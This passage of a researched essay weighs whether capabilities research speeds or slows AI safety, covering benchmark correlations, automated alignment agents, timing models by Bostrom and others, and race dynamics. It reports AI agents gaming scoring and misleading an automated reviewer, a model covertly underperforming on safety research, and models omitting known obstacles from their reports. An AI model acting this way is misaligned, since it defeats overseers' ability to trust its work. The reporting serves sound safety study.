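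This result could change under different assumptions. The model assumes that the lessons of stronger AI come automatically, but people need time to study the systems they have. A reader of the 2022 post offered a choice between ten years of safety research, with access to the right kind of AI only in the last two, and six years with access throughout. Suppose a year without access yields *u* units of knowledge and a year with access yields *v*. The longer period yields 8*u* + 2*v* and the shorter yields 6*v*, so the shorter period produces more knowledge if *v* is more than twice *u*.

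Speeding up capabilities research helps on those numbers, but they are based on the assumption that starting sooner gives people more years with the right kind of system before AI becomes dangerous. Another reader doubted this because the necessary hardware probably existed already and only the capabilities research was missing. In that case, speeding up the research would be like putting every safety researcher to sleep for several years, because they would lose that time and gain nothing in return.

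People may also need a minimum amount of knowledge to avoid catastrophe. If that minimum is 85 units, the partly entangled world is safe whether AI arrives in ten years or eight. If it is 90, that world is safe only if AI takes the full ten years. A small loss of knowledge can therefore raise the probability of catastrophe a lot or not at all. Some problems also take years of work that must be done in a fixed order, which makes lost time harder to make up.

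Finally, *b* depends partly on what people choose to do. A company that assigns nearly all of its AI agents to building the next model can't claim the safety benefits it would get from assigning thousands of them to safety research.

### Whether more capable models are already safer

If capability and safety fully converged, we might expect more capable models to do better on safety tests without any special effort. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tested this expectation in *Safetywashing*.

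Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so a single number could capture about 71% of the variation in the scores. They used this number as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

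| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
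| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. QuALITY, which researchers had used in experiments on supervising AI, therefore correlated more strongly with the capability tests than many of those tests did with one another.

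Ren and colleagues think these safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, so the high correlations shouldn't be taken as evidence of a large *b*. They call it *safetywashing* to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. For example, a company could train a bigger model and report a better TruthfulQA score without learning anything about how to control AI.

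The choice of measure can change whether a safety property appears to depend on capabilities. Two common measures of whether a language model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations of 20.1% and 95.5% with the model's accuracy. The second, the Brier score, also depends directly on accuracy, so a better-informed model gets a better score even if it judges its own uncertainty no better.

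The negative results are more informative about Josh H's spectrum. They count against full convergence, because the stronger models flattered users more and behaved worse in the text games. Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at knowing what is right without being more likely to do it. They warn against relying on that distinction without testing it, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. So Chan was right that some work people call safety research is really capabilities research, but wrong if he meant nearly all of it.

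These results cover models that date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. A correlation also can't show that capability caused the sycophancy, because companies may have trained their stronger models differently. And a low correlation is compatible with either a large or a small *a*. For example, researchers might need very capable models to learn how to fix sycophancy, even though capability alone makes it worse.

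More recent evidence about OpenAI's models fits the negative results better than the positive ones. The company said that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller sister model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but left out known obstacles more often when reporting on their work. It also found that both had become easier to *jailbreak* (trick into answering harmful requests), and it adjusted them in response. Mowshowitz argued in his review that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problems harder. That is a fair worry, but a comparison of a few models from one company can't establish a trend.

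### AI systems as safety researchers

More capable AI could help safety even if it isn't any safer itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built teams of AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks, invented claims and *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in how people measure success).

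Four agents first surveyed the research on a problem. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one powerful chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

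The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use test questions as training data. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check matters because a model that refuses every request would pass many safety tests.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and usually in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

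Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

The contest favored the agents, which could learn from every attempt, while the people submitted an idea and never got to improve it. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the checks on the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

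In a further experiment, the researchers removed one of these advantages by letting some teams of agents choose their own direction, while other teams started from a human idea. They ran each version 30 times. The human ideas made no clear difference, so the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to begin, at least on problems like these.

This is good evidence that *b* is above zero, since AI can now do useful safety research and could not have done so without years of capabilities research. The size of *b* is harder to estimate because the main comparison was between agents and people. Comparing stronger agents with weaker ones would be more useful for estimating what each gain in capability adds.

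The experiment also shows the value of past human work, which in the model belongs partly to *a*. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% built on an approach people published in 2023. In one flattery test, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when they had the survey of existing research, and 20.7% when Chen and colleagues removed it. They ran each version only once, so the exact difference means little. But the agents probably owed much of their speed to knowledge that people had taken years to build up.

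The agents improved small models, with between two and seven billion parameters, so the agents' own capability mattered most. This weakens the argument for building ever stronger models so that safety researchers can study them, and strengthens the argument for building them to help do the research.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can also help to align a model stronger than itself. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the agent had been working to improve that score, and the early version had already received some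 training in good behaviour. The gap in capability between the two models was also tiny compared with the one people would face in supervising an AI far more capable than themselves.

### Research without a reliable score

In all these experiments, the agents could get automatic feedback on whether they were succeeding. Researchers have no automatic test for many of the problems they fear most. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Other failures might appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

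Agents may also cheat. In 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, a monitor caught them breaking the spirit of the rules. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan the rules forbade. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the agents did not try very hard to escape notice, and future agents might try harder.

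*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AI never sabotages it. Much alignment research requires judgments that are hard to check. If AI and human reviewers share blind spots, the research could look convincing but contain a serious mistake that nobody notices. People would then believe they had aligned the next system when they had not.

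In the model, *S* would seem to be growing while some of it was false. That could be worse than learning nothing, because a company that wrongly thinks it has a solution will go ahead, when it might have stopped if it knew it had none. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but AI agents can produce far more work than people have time to check, and copies of the same AI model are likely to make similar errors.

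A current model may also put less effort into safety research than into other work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched tasks as capabilities research. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. If the pattern is common, *b* is smaller than general measures of AI's research ability would suggest.

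Choosing what to work on is among the hardest parts of research to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could make this choice by comparing models' preferences with those of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals on questions like those Anthropic's trainees had worked on. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

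The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, one person's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion increased agreement, partly because some people had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences people felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time.

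The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, its true rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, so it may have done no better than chance. It agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it, and perhaps too little to whether the research was worth doing.

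The comparison may be unfair to both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. The test also counts agreement with experts as correct. If the experts share a mistaken view of what matters, a model with better judgment would score lower.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best on general tests of how well AI works as an agent. Greater general capability evidently doesn't guarantee better judgment about safety research.

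This helps explain why the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did so well without human guidance. They didn't need good taste, because they could try 150 methods and keep the one with the best score. Without a score, someone has to decide which few ideas deserve months of work, and experienced people currently seem to do that better than AI, though not very reliably. As long as that is true, *a* is above zero, and bringing powerful AI forward by two years means losing two years of their judgment.

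## Whether it is better for powerful AI to arrive later

How serious it is to lose two years of safety research depends on whether people would have used those years well or mostly waited for better systems to study. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which is closer to the truth. Some also think delay itself does great harm, because millions of people will die in the meantime who might have been saved by advanced AI.

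### The request to stop

*Request* (2023), a short LessWrong post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks people who advance the most capable AI to stop. Soares calls this work "highly anti-social" and thinks it contributes significantly, in expectation, to the destruction of everything he loves. His claim that the work is bad in expectation is true only if AI will be safer if it arrives later.

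Soares's request applies only to people who work directly on making AI more capable as an end in itself. He exempts alignment researchers whose work sometimes has this effect incidentally, though he thinks some of them accept too much of it. He considers it imperative to build AGI eventually, but expects everyone to die at once if people build it before they understand what they are doing. In the meantime, he suggests, AI researchers could try to find out why current systems work so well, ideally with colleagues who promise not to use the answers to build more powerful systems too soon.

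One reader complained that everybody would claim the exemption, since nobody thinks of themselves as the villain. Another replied that many people consider pushing the frontier a benefit and so wouldn't need an exemption. In the post, Soares states his view of the danger without defending it, which gives such people little reason to change their minds. In the comments, he conceded that some people would rationalise their capabilities research as useful for alignment, but he thought that plenty of others push the frontier directly and that it was worth asking them to stop.

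A third reader thought the goal should be to advance alignment faster than capabilities, not to delay AGI for its own sake. This seems right. A few more months of human life are worth something, but most of the value of a delay comes from what people do with it. Anyone arguing for delay therefore needs to identify work that people would do in the extra time and could not do as well later.

### Problems that take a fixed number of years

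One of the experts who replied to 80,000 Hours, the one who thought capabilities research mainly hastened "the destruction of everything", made an argument of this kind. The expert accepted that some alignment work will become much easier once AGI exists, but argued that other obstacles will remain and that overcoming them takes *serial time*, meaning years of work in which each step has to wait for the one before. Extra people or AI agents don't shorten such work much. For example, doctors who want to know how a drug affects patients after ten years have to wait ten years, however many doctors there are.

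Suppose a problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to work on and 10 years with one, and that humanity would last only 5 years after inventing AGI before someone caused a catastrophe. Researchers complete a twentieth of the work each year before AGI arrives and a tenth each year afterwards. The five years with AGI get them halfway, so they must do the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If *T* is the number of years until AGI, they finish in time only if

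*T*/20 + 5/10 ≥ 1.

If AGI is 12 years away, safety researchers finish their work with a little time to spare. If faster capabilities research brings it forward to nine years, they have done only 95% of the work when the catastrophe comes, and a method for controlling AI that is 95% complete may be useless. Like the simple model of safety knowledge in the last section, this example assumes that researchers get the same help from AGI whether it comes early or late, so an early arrival only leaves them less time.

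The respondent chose these numbers as an illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. If solving the problem takes *k* years with AGI and *w* years remain after AGI arrives, researchers need 20 × (1 − *w*/*k*) years of work before it arrives, or none if *w* is at least *k*.

| Years the problem takes with AGI | Earlier work needed if 5 years remain | Earlier work needed if 2 years remain |
|---|---|---|
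| 10 | 10 years | 16 years |
| 6 | 3.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 4 | none | 10 years |
| 2 | none | none |

Someone who favours speed can therefore reply that AGI would make safety research far more than twice as fast. This is plausible for some problems, since AI agents have beaten experienced researchers' ideas in a few hours. But those agents had a program to score every attempt, and it may well be impossible to write one for serial problems.

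The other way to resist the argument is to lengthen the time after AGI arrives. If developers could be trusted to stop for ten years at that point, researchers could do all the work during that pause. The respondent thought this unrealistic because humanity coordinates too badly to restrain the most mistakenly optimistic developer.

The respondent also conceded that few people can tell which problems are serial, and concluded that the safest rule is not to advance capabilities at all, or to do so only in private. But if few people can identify serial problems, extra years may help less than the example suggests, because researchers could easily spend them on something else.

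### How delay could make the arrival more abrupt

Some people think delay would make powerful AI more dangerous when it arrived, because an *overhang* would build up in the meantime. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, money or knowledge that would let AI capability jump quickly once someone used it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a pause in which nobody trains stronger models but chips and algorithms keep improving. If the effective computing power that a given budget buys tripled each year, it would be 81 times greater after a four-year pause, and the first company to resume training could make four years of progress in a single step. People would also have missed the chance to live with weaker systems and learn from them. In an extreme case, ordinary home computers could run dangerous AI by the end of the pause, and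 nobody could control it.

The expert who told 80,000 Hours that published work on the main obstacles to AGI was probably harmful had nevertheless made a similar argument about money. If companies spend more on large models now, they have less room to increase their spending suddenly later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nearly dangerous system costs $10 billion to train and a dangerous one costs $100 billion. Getting from one to the other takes a little over three years if spending doubles every year, but only one year if investors hold back at first and then raise spending tenfold in a single year. The steadier growth would give people more time with systems close to AGI. In that time alignment would attract more attention, researchers could test their ideas on realistic systems, and institutions could adapt.

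This respondent saw limits to the argument. Companies that spend more on large models usually also do more research on the main obstacles to AGI, which brings AGI closer. Much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and the field is growing anyway. Investment in AI has also grown enormously since the charity published this reply, so less of this overhang can remain.

An overhang makes delay harmful only if the unused resource keeps growing during the delay and somebody is free to use it all at once afterwards. The extra time near AGI must also be worth more than the earlier years that people gave up for it. These conditions fit a pause in training large models better than they fit a researcher who declines to invent a new training method. A method that nobody has discovered can't be stockpiled. Other people may discover it later, but they will still need time to do so. The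 overhang argument therefore supports investment in today's methods more strongly than research into better ones.

A broad enough ban could also stop the overhang from building up. As Bostrom notes, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky want governments to ban research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure for advanced AI, as well as advanced AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that the world would forgo some beneficial AI and that the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian rule, though it says fewer than the present course does. So a narrow pause leaves an overhang, but a ban wide enough to prevent one gives governments much more control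 over computing and research.

### How the current pace affects both arguments

In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how fast research was going at Anthropic. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

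Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis too. "RSI" stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.

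Other measurements also point to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

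In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks such measurements mislead because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much less well on real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so he and METR were mostly looking at different companies and both could be right.

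Suppose METR is right and the rest of the industry keeps up. If AGI was 12 years away at the old pace, it is six years away at the new one. In the example of the 20-year problem, researchers will now have done only 80% of the work when AGI arrives, instead of all of it. This strengthens the case for delay, unless AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. If it doubled the pace of both, six years of safety research would achieve what twelve would have before. An equal speedup is least likely for serial problems, where adding parallel agents helps least.

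Faster progress also weakens the argument for spending early, which was mainly that it would allow a longer period with systems near AGI. If AI is driving the acceleration, that period shrinks even if spending grows gradually. At twice the pace, the three years between nearly dangerous and dangerous systems become about a year and a half. People may then not have time to check each new model before it starts work on its successor.

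### If only people now alive count

Even if everyone agreed how much safer a year's delay would make AI, they could disagree about whether to accept it. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people that is about 0.7%. Imagine that a safe superintelligence could prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and let *r* be the amount by which a year's delay reduces the probability of extinction. The delay saves more of the people now alive than it costs if

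*r* × 8.2 billion > 60 million,

which means that *r* must be more than about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth a year. Cutting it from 10% to 9.5% would not.

This rough figure favours speed somewhat too much. No technology would save everyone on its first day. AI that causes a catastrophe also saves nobody, so deaths during a delay should count only in proportion to the chance of success. If the risk is 50%, this weighting alone lowers the break-even point to about 0.4 percentage points. Letting people live for centuries would make less difference than one might expect, because people who die during the delay would lose those centuries, but so would everyone who dies in an extinction. If AI would only cure diseases, the break-even point falls, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction also kills children.

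This reasoning also supports only a limited delay, since no delay can remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 10%, waiting about 14 years loses as many lives as it saves, even if AI is perfectly safe by the end. If the risk is 1%, the limit is about 16 months.

Bostrom starts from the same concern for living people and defends much larger risks. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In his first calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, their chance of dying each year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. The choice is between launching it now and never launching it. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer life on average when

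(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom then asks how long it would be best to wait. The table gives some of his answers. "10% a year" means safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so a risk of 20% falls to 18% in the first year.

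| How fast the risk falls | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast.

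In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is eight months, when superintelligence would still have more than an 18% chance of killing everyone. This result depends on his assumption that each person has the same 2.5% chance of dying every year, which he chose to give people 40 more years on average. That is more than three times the actual death rate of about 0.7%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than his calculation implies. If we use 0.7% in his formula instead, the best wait rises to more than eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the correction is large enough to favor waiting considerably longer than eight months.

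Bostrom also considers that people may care less about years in the distant future. If they discount them by 3% a year, the best wait in the same case is 2.6 years. He also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Better medicine would matter too, because people who are not about to die can wait longer. If we became confident that some other treatment would soon cut deaths from ageing by 90%, we could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year delay than now occur in ten years.

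Bostrom's most elaborate model comes closest to a defense of capabilities research. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have launched.

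Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect such a burst of progress, but the rates are assumptions. The plan also depends on the pause, and he acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead. If nobody can pause for 1.3 years, hurrying brings the danger forward and leaves little time for the safety work that was supposed to justify it. The 80,000 Hours respondent who favoured delay expected this. That respondent and Bostrom agree that AGI will make safety research easier, and disagree mainly about how much easier and how long people will have to take advantage of it.

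Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on these models. He says that nobody controls the timing of AI, and that a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects or less careful countries.

### Whether living people care only about themselves

Several critics think Bostrom left out most of what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

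In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit if AI arrived sooner, and that AI could explain the world to us better than anyone does now. He granted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which is a big concession because extinction would frustrate that wish.

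Habryka objected that, if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view he was exploring is not his whole ethics, and that governments do far more for present citizens than for people who may live thousands of years from now. Habryka accepted the second point but thought it proved little. He argued that almost any elected politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily.

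Another reader doubted that people care so much about posterity, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. The survey is relevant evidence, but the case for delay doesn't require people to care about future generations as much as they care about themselves.

### If future people count too

Bostrom is an unlikely critic of delay, because he helped make the best-known argument for it. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he showed that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In a 2013 sentence that Häggström quotes, he wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He also knew the opposite argument, that concern for present people favours speed, which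 appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book.

The break-even calculation shows how much depends on this choice. The table assumes that about 130 million people are born every year for as long as humanity survives and that each life counts equally.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 0.7 percentage points |
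| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 138 billion | 0.04 percentage points |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | 130 trillion | 0.00005 percentage points |

Two people who share every belief about AI can still disagree about whether research that brings it a year closer is harmful, because they count different people's lives. Suppose both think a year's delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.8%. One counts only people now alive. By her count, the delay saves about 16 million lives on average but loses 60 million, so she rejects it. The other also counts people born in the next thousand years, which raises the average number of lives saved to about 276 million, so he accepts it.

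The second person doesn't have to value the future very highly. If each future life counted only 1% as much as a present one, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, the break-even reduction would be about 0.005 points, far below the 0.2 points in the example.

Concern for the future doesn't justify waiting forever. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also cause extinction, and a safe superintelligence might prevent it. If these other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to offset them. The tiny figures in the table then no longer apply, though a reduction of 0.2 points would still justify the delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed AI against such background dangers and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational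 gamble for humanity. Such estimates are very speculative, as Binder says, but they show that someone who cares about the distant future will eventually want to build powerful AI, as Soares does.

### Whether the narrower view still favours slowing down

Habryka had earlier argued with another commenter over how much the case for slowing AI down depends on counting future people. Habryka, who does count them, thought the case was a lot weaker without them. He estimated that people who care only about the living should slow AI down only when each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 1%. He thought anyone who consistently followed this rule would probably cause extinction within a century, because a 1% risk every year for 100 years gives a 63% chance of disaster. Still, he thought that even people who care only about the living would be foolish to rush as companies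 are doing now.

The other commenter disagreed with the arithmetic, arguing that people would not face the same gamble every year and would have few similar choices left once they had built superintelligence safely. This reply is good if the danger comes mainly from a single transition, but weaker if each new generation of AI brings a fresh risk.

The commenter also thought that even the narrower view supported waiting about ten years before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. During the delay, people could use tightly controlled systems, as capable as the best human experts or a little less so, to do safety research and perhaps to reduce deaths from disease. By the rough calculation above, a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by around seven percentage points, or less if the controlled systems saved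 many lives. Someone who puts the risk at 5% couldn't accept that, but someone who puts it at 40% and thinks ten years of work could halve it should accept it readily, even without considering future generations.

The commenter saw only about a 7% chance that the world will take as much care as the narrower view recommends. If that is right, people who fear AI can agree that companies should go more slowly than they do now, whether or not they count future generations. They would disagree over a pause of several decades, which the commenter thought the narrower view could not support.

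## Whether it matters who builds it first

Companies that agree they should go more slowly usually add that they cannot do so alone. They argue that if a careful company holds back, a less careful one will build powerful AI first, and everyone will be in more danger. On this view, capabilities research could generally raise the risk but lower it when a careful company does it.

### The case for a careful developer

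Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company on these grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train AI, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

A company that does these things well can also affect its rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and may have to match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. He has a large stake in this being true, and he doesn't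 name any particular practice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more guarded case in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character its AI, Claude, should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges that the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A company with frontier models can study them and publish the results, show people how they misbehave, and support regulation with evidence that outsiders lack. He weighs these benefits against Anthropic's part in speeding up AI and intensifying competition.

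Carlsmith feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of its safety researchers might be working for governments, nonprofits or other AI companies, where they might do more good.

Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of building powerful AI first, and the risk in that case is 10%. But the extra competition makes its rivals hurry, so the risk if one of them is first rises to 22%. The total risk is then

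1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 22% = 18%.

Joining has lowered the risk by two percentage points, even though the company is building something that might kill everyone and has made its rivals more dangerous. Other numbers give different results.

| Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk if it joins (20% if it stays out) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% | 22% |
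| 18% | 22% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 16% | 14% |

The company makes things worse if it speeds up its rivals too much, or if it is only slightly more careful than they are. It does the most good when its example makes its rivals safer. In this scenario the rivals are twice as likely to be first, so cutting their risk by one percentage point reduces the overall risk as much as cutting the company's own by two. Amodei admits there is a tension, because leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

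Safety practices differ between companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. But the rankings can change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Anyone who supports today's most careful company is therefore betting that it will still be careful when its AI becomes dangerous. The grades also don't measure how likely a company's AI is to cause a catastrophe.

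Carlsmith thinks no company is careful enough or has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to hope the problem turns out to be easy, or else to get AI systems to solve it. Those systems would have to work quickly and under commercial pressure, while people struggled to check their work and could not learn from the worst failures by trial and error. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic might well play an important part in such a disaster.

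He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the danger of building it. He thinks this is probably true even for people who care only about themselves, since they would do better to wait at least a few years. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it instead. He warns that people can also use this as an excuse when they just want to take part in building it.

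Amodei wants to continue partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, but also because of its benefits and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If every rival stopped, Carlsmith's justification for building superintelligence would disappear, but two of Amodei's three reasons would remain.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

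Developers who build AI because they expect others to build it anyway can make that expectation come true. In one version of this problem, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that a country such as the United States should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, they use a prisoner's dilemma to set out this view. Its supporters fear that the first country with AGI will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate all the others. The table shows how good each outcome is for countries A and B, according to this view.

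| | A holds back | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **B races** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's *dominant strategy*. The same is true for B, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

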